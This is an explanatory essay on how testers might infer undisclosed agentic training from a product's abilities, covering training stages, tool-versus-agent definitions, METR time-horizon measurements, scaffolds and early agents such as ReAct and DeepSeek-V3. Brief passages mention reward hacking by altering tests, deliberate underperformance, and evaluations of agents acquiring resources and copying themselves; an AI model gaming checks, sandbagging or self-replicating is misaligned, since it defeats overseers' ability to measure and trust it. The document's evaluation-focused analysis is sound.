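# Inferring hidden agentic training from the capabilities of released AI products

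## The question and the training stages behind it

Companies that release AI products usually say something about how they trained them. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training, but they can use the product and check whether its skills fit the company's description. For example, a developer may say that its product is a tool and that it trained no agents, yet the product behaves much like an agent. Someone then has to judge whether that skill is evidence of training that the developer didn't disclose.

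Suppose a company sells a product for answering questions about software. A tester gives it a terminal, a description of a bug, and access to the repository that holds the program's files. The product lists the files, searches for the faulty function, edits it and runs the program's tests. Two tests fail, so it reads the error message, undoes half of the edit, changes a different file and runs the tests again. After forty steps, every test passes without anyone having helped. The company's documentation mentions only training in conversation, solving written problems and looking things up with a search engine.

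An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results without a person directing each step. The product acted as an agent for those forty steps. Whether the company trained it to do so is a separate question. Agentic training means training a model on trajectories, or rewarding it for completing multi-step tasks in an environment where its actions have effects. A trajectory is a record of the actions, the environment's responses and the outcome in one attempt at a task. The company may have done this training without disclosing it.

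The model's ability may also come from something other than agentic training by the company. Tool training, in which a model learns to call a search engine or a calculator once or a few times, could carry over to longer chains of calls. So could reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through problems at length in text, with no environment to act in. The web may hold enough records of other companies' agents at work for a model to have learned the pattern from them. The company may have trained its model on the outputs of somebody else's agent, which is a form of distillation. Or the ability may come from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In this example the tester supplied part of the scaffold.

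These explanations can all be partly true of the same product, and they differ in what they imply about the company's honesty. A good scaffold involves no training. Agent records in web data could enter a model without anyone at the company noticing. Copying another firm's agent is harder to excuse, because the copied outputs are trajectories and training on them is agentic training by the definition above, even if the company never ran its own agent.

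### How a model is made, and where agent data gets in

Developers make a language model in stages. In the first major stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text across a very large part of the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but has not been trained to follow instructions.

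*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the chip maker NVIDIA prepares its Nemotron models for agent work, reports that pretraining collections usually contain almost no agent interactions. Part of the reason is that agent records are long. Those in NVIDIA's collection average somewhat under 40,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while developers typically pretrain on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000. Another difficulty is that pretraining normally teaches a model to predict every token, and agent records are full of error messages and file listings from the environment, which an agent needs to read but not write.

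Late in pretraining, or just after it, many developers switch to selected data, a phase commonly called midtraining. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the usual pattern as less general web text, more code, science and worked reasoning, and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) that falls quickly. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training.

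That looseness matters here because midtraining is now one of the main stages at which models are trained on agent data. About two-thirds of NVIDIA's midtraining mixture consists of ordinary traces of programmers' work, such as bug reports with the changes that fixed them, whole repositories, and logs from automatic builds. Another tenth consists of more than a million agent trajectories, each with about thirty tool calls. Singhal and colleagues included these to teach skills that the other material lacks, such as multi-step tool use, testing changes and recovering from failures. Those skills fairly describe what the question-answering product did with the repository. They exclude the environment's replies from the training objective, so the model learns only from the agent's side of the record. The trajectories come from more than ten scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude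 Code. A scaffold from one company can run another company's model, so the scaffold alone does not show whose model produced a trajectory.

Other developers besides NVIDIA do this. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the developers ran an agent on more than a million tasks built from code repositories and kept the valid, complete trajectories for midtraining. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the training of one 30-billion-parameter model into five stages and calls all of them pretraining, although the data includes trajectories from the third stage on. A company could therefore truthfully say that its post-training included no agent data, even if it had already trained the model on a million trajectories. A model described as a "base model" may also have been trained on agent data. Anyone checking a company's statement about agent data needs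 to know which training stages it covers.

Post-training is everything that comes after. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. A trajectory fits this format easily because it is one long worked example. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes fine-tuning on trajectories of web research, software repair and terminal work. One experiment used 22,309 trajectories, a small collection next to NVIDIA's, and 15,748 of them had passed an automatic check. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone produced worse agents than mixing it with general instruction data. If other developers find the same, agent data will tend to be part of a large general mixture, and a short public description of that mixture could easily omit it. Distillation often happens at this stage too, and it can require little data. The *International AI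 Safety Report 2026* cites cases in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

The other part of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, divided current practice into three regimes. In one, the model learns to produce a chain of reasoning before it answers problems with checkable answers. In another, which he calls "agentic training", it learns to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people. The third rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would.

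Reasoning training and agentic training can use similar code, even though they look quite different when described. *MidTool* (2026) describes two small models that went through midtraining on tool use, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with up to twenty turns per attempt. The paper lists the turn limit in a table of settings, next to the learning rate. A developer with a working system for reasoning training has to add an environment that responds to the model's actions, which takes real engineering, but can keep the same method of reward.

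After training, the developer combines the model with other software and releases the resulting system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Testers normally use the system rather than the model alone. Developers also continue fine-tuning after release, so an accurate description of the training may be out of date within months.

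### Agent and tool

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that the older textbook definition of an agent, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, includes a thermostat. Researchers who work on language models use the term more narrowly, and many treat agency as a spectrum. A system counts as more agentic if its environment is complex, it pursues a goal without instructions on how to reach it, and it needs little supervision.

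Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and identified four properties that vary by degree: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the system can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. A system can score high on one and low on another. For example, a driverless taxi is highly autonomous but does only one kind of task, while a chatbot without tools can discuss nearly anything but can't take even a simple action like renaming a file.

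At the other end, a tool answers a question or performs an operation when a person asks, and leaves the next step to them. No natural boundary separates tools from agents. One call to a search engine is tool use and running forty commands to track down a bug is agency, but nobody has a principled reason to put the boundary at five calls or at fifteen. People who accept the distinction still disagree about whether tool training is already a mild form of agentic training.

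*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) holds that agency comes in degrees, depending on a system's intelligence, how strongly it is directed at goals, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. The paper concedes that a user can turn a non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and feeding it the results of each action. A competent programmer can write that loop in an afternoon. Agency can therefore come from how people use a model as well as from how the developer trained it, and a test of a finished product measures both together.

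### The proposals to stop at tools

Detecting hidden agentic training matters because some researchers and campaigners want developers to build only tools, or at least to meet much stricter conditions before building agents.

One such scheme is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, reads the initials AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sorts AI systems by how many of the three they are strong in. A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope and does things nobody specifically trained it to do, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. The institute worries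 about systems that combine all three, because they could replace people outright and, it holds, nobody knows how to control them.

The obligations rise steeply with the count. A developer of a general, expert-level model with weak autonomy would have to register the training with a national authority and, before release, get approval for an estimate that puts the risk of major harm below a set level. If the model were also strongly autonomous, the authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and then certify a formal proof that the system meets its specification, including a kill-switch that no one can remove. A developer would therefore have an obvious motive to call its agent a tool, to avoid the stricter requirements.

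The scheme's only outright prohibition applies to systems above a limit on computing power (10^27 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use), until countries agree to lift it, so the scheme does not ban agents as such. The institute uses "Tool AI" to mean AI that people can control with a degree of assurance that matches its risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, argues at greater length for tools in place of AGI, and he counts "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among the tools.

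Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the danger lies in systems that pursue goals, because nobody can yet specify goals safely and because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself and gain control over its surroundings. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain observations and estimate probabilities without goals of its own. Bengio launched an organisation to build it, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the consequences of the model's released answers must never serve as a reward signal in training. Any agency the system needs goes into separate scaffolding code that people can audit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues grant that such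 a predictor could still form part of an agentic system.

The two proposals would treat the repaired repository differently. Forty unsupervised steps are strong evidence of strong autonomy under the institute's definition, whatever the training was, and an inspector could stop there. They are only weak evidence about whether the developer met the 2026 condition on training, since a predictor that met it might do as much inside a good scaffold. A rule like the second, which concerns what the developer did, forces an inspector to reason backwards from skill to training.

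No law or treaty bans training agents. The Future of Life Institute's statement of September 2025 only calls for a prohibition, and that prohibition would cover superintelligence, which is narrower. Leading developers train agents openly. Singhal and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models with a midtraining stage of agentic data, and Bengio describes agentic training as an ordinary part of making today's advanced models. Companies also advertise the results. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a 74.2% pass rate on Deep-SWE, a test of software tasks, up from 54.4% for the previous model. In July 2026, Anthropic listed agentic coding, computer use and long projects first among the gains for Claude Opus 5. A developer in 2026 therefore has little reason to hide agentic training, and the company with the question-answering product is so far hypothetical.

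If a rule did come, released products would be an obvious place to check compliance. Most ways of verifying an AI agreement need access to chips, data centres or company records, which requires somebody's cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, partly because companies are protecting trade secrets. Without any such cooperation, anyone with an account can give a released product the broken repository, run the test fifty times and publish the results for others to repeat, but they can test only the version that the developer chose to release.

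## Measuring planning, tool use and error recovery in a product

Testing a product fifty times on the same broken repository shows how often it repairs that repository. Judging whether the company trained an agent requires results from many tasks, collected in a way that allows comparison with other models. The product in the example planned over many steps, used its tools reliably and recovered from its own mistakes. Testers can measure each of these skills, though the measurements overlap a good deal.

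### Planning and the time horizon

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled human needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and security, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips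 takes eight hours. Tasks under a minute test knowledge and require no agency, so a horizon of a few seconds doesn't measure planning.

The models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of task length. Their formula is equivalent to

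p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the formula gives one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. Those two points imply a β close to 1, which reduces the formula to h / (h + t). A 15-minute task then gives 59/74, or 80%, and a four-hour task gives 59/299, or 20%. Across models, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon.

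METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that the model works alone for two hours. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

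Success at that kind of work takes planning, competent tool use, sound reasoning and persistence, so a tester who wants to isolate planning has to read the failures. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. They blamed an unworkable plan or a bad choice of tools for four of the GPT-4 failures and six of the o1 failures. Giving up too early accounted for more, with eight GPT-4 failures and sixteen o1 failures. The horizon therefore measures agentic performance as a whole, of which planning is one part.

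The figures below show how fast horizons have grown. METR published the first four when it moved to its current set of 228 tasks, and has since corrected a statistical setting that affected its measurements. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
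| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because few of the tasks are still hard enough for the strongest models to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those; the rest are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Stronger models have come out since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting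 harder to measure. A tester can therefore show that a product near the frontier has a long horizon, but can't determine its length.

Shorter horizons are also hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A product with a 15-minute horizon may therefore be barely better than one with a 4-minute horizon, while the difference between 30 minutes and 5 hours is large. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would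 shift every model's horizon in the same direction, so a comparison of two products on the same tasks is more reliable than either figure alone.

The comparison also has to stay within one kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) extrapolates METR's results to September 2026 and estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam's figure is a projection from another index, and the two sets of tasks differ in more than realism, but the gap is still too wide to compare a product's record on office work with METR's software horizons.

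### Tool use and repeated trials

The simplest measure of tool use is the valid-call rate, the share of attempted calls that a tool could execute. A call is invalid if it names a tool that doesn't exist, omits a required detail or breaks the required format. If a product attempts 400 calls and 388 of them run, its rate is 97%. A high rate can overstate the model's skill, because some interfaces force its output into the right format. A search for the wrong function also counts as a valid call, so someone has to judge whether each call made sense at that point in the task.

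Measuring reliability over whole tasks requires repeated trials, and the result depends heavily on which of two figures the tester reports. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a product that succeeds 70% of the time, with five independent tries, pass@k is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%, and pass^k is 0.7^5, or 17%. Pass@k shows whether the product has a skill at all, while pass^k is closer to what "uses tools reliably" means.

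Both sums assume that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries are independent. In practice, a product tends to succeed at a given task every time or fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI system repeated one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR describes the same pattern in GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

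Suppose that the mixed third succeeds half the time. The overall success rate is then 50%. With six tries per task, as is METR's practice, the product succeeds at least once on 66% of tasks and every time on 34%. A tester who assumed the tries were independent would have predicted 98% and 2%. Fifty runs on one repository therefore provide much less information than they seem to, and a tester with money for fifty runs would usually learn more from five runs on each of ten repositories.

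### Recovery, and the arithmetic that links the three

A recovery rate is the share of failed steps that the product follows with a useful correction. Before testing, the tester has to define what counts as a failed step, how soon the correction must come, and whether it must solve the problem or only be a sensible attempt. Errors that produce a message are easy to find, but the product and the tester may both miss an edit that silently breaks another part of the program. Leaving out such errors will make the recovery rate too high.

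Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by the cause of failure. Twelve of the 31 GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the 32 for o1. They took this as evidence that newer models adapt better to mistakes. These counts cover only failed runs, so they aren't a recovery rate, which would also have to include runs in which the model made an error, fixed it and succeeded.

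A good product also makes few errors to study. If one step in a hundred fails, a tester needs about 10,000 steps to see 100 failures, and even then a measured recovery rate of 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The tester can get failures in fewer steps by planting faults, such as making a command time out, renaming a file halfway through a task, or returning an error on the first call, and then watching what the product does next.

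Small differences in these rates have large effects over a long task. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task. The chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the product repairs 60% of its errors, only 0.4% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance rises to 0.996^100, or about 67%. In general, with error rate e, recovery rate r and n steps,

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

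Repairing errors raises the length of task that this product has an even chance of finishing from 69 steps to 173, without any improvement in its planning. A product that made errors on only 0.4% of steps and never repaired any would have the same success rate. A tester therefore can't tell from success rates alone whether a product avoids mistakes or fixes them, and has to read the step-by-step record to find out.

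The three signs are not independent. Better tool use lowers e, better recovery raises r, and either change lengthens the time horizon. Treating a long horizon, clean tool calls and good recovery as separate evidence for agentic training therefore counts much of the same evidence more than once.

The formula simplifies by assuming that every step is equally risky and that repairing an error takes no extra work. If that were right, and if the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was about five times. Success falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, as one would expect if some long tasks are easy for a model and some short ones are too hard.

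### How the test set-up changes the score

All of these numbers depend on the model, the software around it and the effort the tester put in. METR's staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures caused by the set-up rather than by the model's ability. They then run the main set of tasks. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

METR's test of o1-preview, an early reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, shows what can happen when that time is short. METR found that o1-preview did not outperform the best public model METR had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities, because a small amount of work on the scaffold had already raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Kwa and colleagues later gave o1-preview and o1 a slightly different scaffold from the other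 models, because the two seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and acting as agents generally. A tester who had stopped at the first scaffold would have reported weaker performance than users could get by improving it.

A low score is therefore only a lower bound on what the product can do. A developer may also have trained the product to underperform, which is a separate problem. The o1-preview case complicates the search for hidden training because a model's need for special handling is itself a clue about its training. A model that acts well only in a scaffold built around its weaknesses seems less likely to have had agentic training than one that works in any reasonable loop.

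Some changes of scaffold matter less. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the widely used framework Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria. The estimated horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3 but rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the intervals were wide enough to cover both changes. On the larger set of tasks, each of the three models METR compared had almost the same horizon in both scaffolds. A difference of a third between two products measured in different scaffolds is therefore not good evidence that the underlying models differ.

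Token limits and scoring methods can also distort results. A product that needs forty steps will fail if the tester's token limit runs out after thirty, so METR checks whether each model had enough tokens. Reward hacking can make scores too high, because a model passes the automatic check without doing the task, for example by altering the tests. METR searches for such runs and has people review them before it calculates a score. It has also found that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

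It is sensible to measure twice, once with a bare loop and once with the best scaffold the tester can build in a fixed time. METR's basic scaffold is an example of a bare loop, providing Python, a command line and simple handling of long records. Publishing both results, with the token limits and the number of runs, shows how much the tester's own software contributed.

### Products without tools, and products with hidden ones

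A tester can run an agent test on a product that offers only a text box by describing a set of commands in the prompt and asking for one command per reply. A small program or a person carries out each command and pastes the result back as the next message. Kwa and colleagues note that all their tasks from HCAST, the largest of their three collections, can be solved by editing text through a command line, so a product that only reads and writes text can attempt them. The product must still be able to process a long record of commands and results. GPT-2 couldn't hold enough text to work in METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a score of zero on the longer tasks.

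This arrangement puts the product at a disadvantage, because the command format is new to it and it may have hidden instructions to behave as a chat assistant. The tester should try several formats before recording a failure. In a quicker test without the loop, the tester shows the product the record of a half-finished task that ends in an error and asks for the next command. This measures recovery at a single point but not whether the product can keep going for another thirty steps.

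Products such as ChatGPT already include a scaffold, the software around the model, so a single reply may hide a dozen steps. If the developer also sells direct access to the model, the tester can run the same tasks through both, and a large difference in results suggests the scaffold is responsible. Otherwise the tester has to look for things a model could hardly do alone. For example, the tester can give the product the address of a new web page on their own server and check the server's log for a visit. They can also ask for the cryptographic hash of a random string, which takes so much calculation that a correct answer within a second or two almost certainly came from running code. Response times and charges that rise steeply on tasks where the visible answer stays short are also evidence of hidden steps.

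Hidden retries are harder to detect, and they distort the numbers most. Suppose a product attempts each task four times, runs the tests on every attempt and shows the user only one that passed. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, the user sees a success rate of 94%. That figure is the model's pass@4, which is easily mistaken for its success rate on a single run, and a few lines of selection software account for the difference.

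## What language models did as agents before they were trained for it

A tester who has measured a product's planning, tool use and recovery needs a baseline, and the obvious one is models that people ran as agents before developers routinely trained models for that. Researchers have run language models in agent loops since 2022. By early 2025 they had tested several generations, from models that failed every task longer than a minute to models that finished half-hour tasks about half the time.

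### Prompts and loops

Many later agents follow the method in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The prompt contained a few records of people doing similar tasks, with each person's thoughts written between the actions. The model then continued the pattern for a new task. Any thought it wrote had no effect outside the model but became part of the text it read next. When it wrote an action, a program carried it out and added the result to the text, and the model wrote the next line.

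One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The player gets a goal, such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp, and may have to search more than 50 places. With two examples in the prompt, PaLM won an average of 57% of 134 new games across six prompts, and 71% with the best prompt. An agent that other researchers had trained to imitate 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task won 37%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, PaLM bought a suitable product 40% of the time. An agent trained by imitation succeeded 29% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning didn't improve its results. Human experts succeeded 60% of the time.

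So even in 2022, a model with no agentic training could outperform agents trained extensively for the task. But those agents were far smaller than PaLM, so the comparison is a poor test of what training adds. Yao and colleagues ran a fairer test on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful trajectories, and the 62-billion-parameter version then outperformed the 540-billion-parameter version with any of the prompts.

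Researchers dispute how much planning the prompted model did. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld results to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test tasks, and reports that changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. If that is right, the model was largely adapting an example it had just read. A tester who puts worked examples in the prompt should therefore expect some agent-like behaviour from almost any strong model, and should also run the tasks without the examples.

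AutoGPT brought the idea to the public on 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small video game company, wrote it as a program that called OpenAI's models repeatedly without training them. The user entered a name and role for the agent, a main objective and up to five smaller goals. The model broke the objective into sub-tasks and chose an action, such as searching the web or writing a file. The program carried out the action, stored the result in memory and prompted the model for the next action. BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima released at about the same time, also did no training and worked from a task list. The model did the first task on the list, and further calls to the model used the result to add new tasks and reorder the list.

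Both attracted a lot of attention but seldom finished anything difficult. AutoGPT often got stuck repeating a sub-task, apparently because the model could take in only a limited amount of text and lost track of what it had already done. It also built on its own false statements as if they were facts. Yao and colleagues had seen similar loops in PaLM. They read a sample of its failures on the Wikipedia questions and found that 47% involved faulty reasoning, a category that included repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

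### The first measurements

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), ARC Evals (later METR) studied whether an AI system could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to problems it met. The group built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude, without any fine-tuning for the purpose, and gave each agent the same 12 tasks. The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 pairings of agent and task, all on the easier tasks.

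These results depended partly on the agents' software. One commenter reported taking about twenty minutes to get a publicly available agent to find the email addresses of a company's employees. The commenter thought a moderately technical person could piece together solutions to nearly all the tasks. The evaluators replied that they had never claimed GPT-4 couldn't do the tasks.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a computer terminal, a database, a card game and ALFWorld. It scaled the scores so that the average model got 1 in each environment, then averaged them across all eight. GPT-4 scored 4.01, Claude 2 scored 2.49 and GPT-3.5 scored 2.32. The openly available models averaged 0.51, and the best of them scored 0.96.

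GPT-4 succeeded in 78% of the ALFWorld games, which take about 35 turns each, but in only 42% of the terminal problems, which take about eight. It could manage a run of 35 or 40 steps in 2023 if each step was simple and the environment gave it a short list of allowed actions, so a run of that length is not remarkable in itself.

Across all the models, how runs failed depended on the environment. In the database tasks, 53% of runs ended because the model broke the required format. In ALFWorld, 64% ended with an action that wasn't on the list of allowed actions. When models had to answer questions by searching a large store of linked facts, 68% of runs used up their turns or fell into repetition. A stricter prompt or a format checker can fix the first two problems, but running out of turns is closer to what people mean by poor planning.

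In the same study, Vicuna-13b scored 0.93 and Llama-2-13b-chat scored 0.77, although both started from the same base model. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. This ordinary chat data from a stronger model may have improved Vicuna's performance as an agent, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

*WebArena* (2023) set 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and similar websites. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of them, and people completed 78.24%. Later scaffolds did much better with models of the same family. *WebOperator* (2025) lists 35.5% for one that used GPT-4 and 45.7% for another that used GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the difference may come from newer versions of the models. Even so, a score of 40% on these websites would not alone be a reason to suspect hidden training in a product from 2023.

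SWE-bench followed in October 2023, with 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved about 2% of them. In that first test, the model received files that a search program had selected and wrote a single patch, without an agent loop that would let it run the code or see error messages. The score is therefore a poor baseline for a product that can do both.

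METR's time horizons put several of these models on one scale. METR published the figures below in June 2025, with the newest models of that time. It has since changed its tasks, so these figures shouldn't be mixed with its later ones. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it used the closest versions still available.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
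| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 14 to 58 seconds | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 10.3 minutes | 1 minute |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 4.4 to 18.1 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 minutes | 8.8 to 34.7 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 minutes | 13.7 to 50.6 minutes | 4.3 minutes |

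The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is the largest in the table, a factor of nine. The first two horizons don't measure agency, because Kwa and colleagues found that models from before 2023 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful cases for judging a recent product. They are much stronger than GPT-4, anyone can download them, and DeepSeek has published more about their training than OpenAI or Anthropic publish about their own models. V3 is a chat model, and R1 starts from the same base model and adds a large amount of reasoning training.

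METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* reports how V3 did on 83 software, machine learning and security tasks that take people between five minutes and eight hours. V3 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert about half an hour, the same as the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024.

V3 needed a lot of help from its scaffold. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but not for V3, so METR switched to a more elaborate one called Triframe. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan, then three possible commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the software runs the one with the highest average. A careless command runs only if it outscores the other five, which should lower the error rate at each step of a long task.

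METR described DeepSeek-V3 as good at programming and answering questions but weak as an agent, and noted that it "seemed unaware it was an AI model". It sometimes tried the same action a very large number of times, which METR thought resembled the looping of a base model. It also made up output for commands that had produced none, and misread its own results because it got simple arithmetic wrong. METR concluded that DeepSeek didn't seem to have trained V3 to be an agent.

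That conclusion about training is inferred from V3's behaviour. The model had the programming knowledge for the tasks but handled the agent loop badly, as one would expect from a capable model that had seen few agentic trajectories in training. METR was less sure how much agentic training would have added. It speculates in one passage of its report that fine-tuning V3 for agency wouldn't change the results significantly, and in another that basic post-training for agency could improve the model's agentic capabilities significantly.

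Comparing R1 with V3 helps show what reasoning training does for a model like V3. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* used 76 tasks, nearly all from the earlier set, and put R1's horizon slightly above 35 minutes and V3's slightly below 33. METR called the small difference surprising. R1 beat V3 by 30 and 38 percentage points on two competitive programming tests, but by only seven on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench problems. Reasoning training had made R1 much better at self-contained puzzles but had improved its work inside a repository far less.

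R1's failures were also typical of a model without practice as an agent. While reasoning, it sometimes wrote as if it had called a tool and made up the result. When told to give exactly one command, it occasionally gave several or none. METR also found that it was bad at recovering from mistakes. It would fail to debug its own code over several attempts, when starting again might have worked better.

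The June 2025 measurements in the table are more consistent with a benefit from reasoning. METR ran both models eight times on each of 131 tasks, added a set of very short tasks, and found R1's horizon 46% longer than V3's. The intervals overlap so much that R1's true horizon could be the same as V3's or twice as long. METR also spent only about one working day per model trying to get good performance from it.

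OpenAI's models show a larger difference. In the same data, GPT-4o has a horizon of 9 minutes and the reasoning model o1-preview has a horizon of 22 minutes. OpenAI's reasoning training may have carried over better, or o1-preview may have had some agentic training or started from a stronger base. OpenAI hasn't published enough to decide between these explanations, so DeepSeek's pair remains the better-documented comparison, though it is only one pair.

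### What DeepSeek declared

DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the pretraining data for V3's base model came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it added no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from other companies' models as a result. For the last part of pretraining, when a developer might be most tempted to add selected material, DeepSeek says that the data also came from web crawling and that it didn't deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models.

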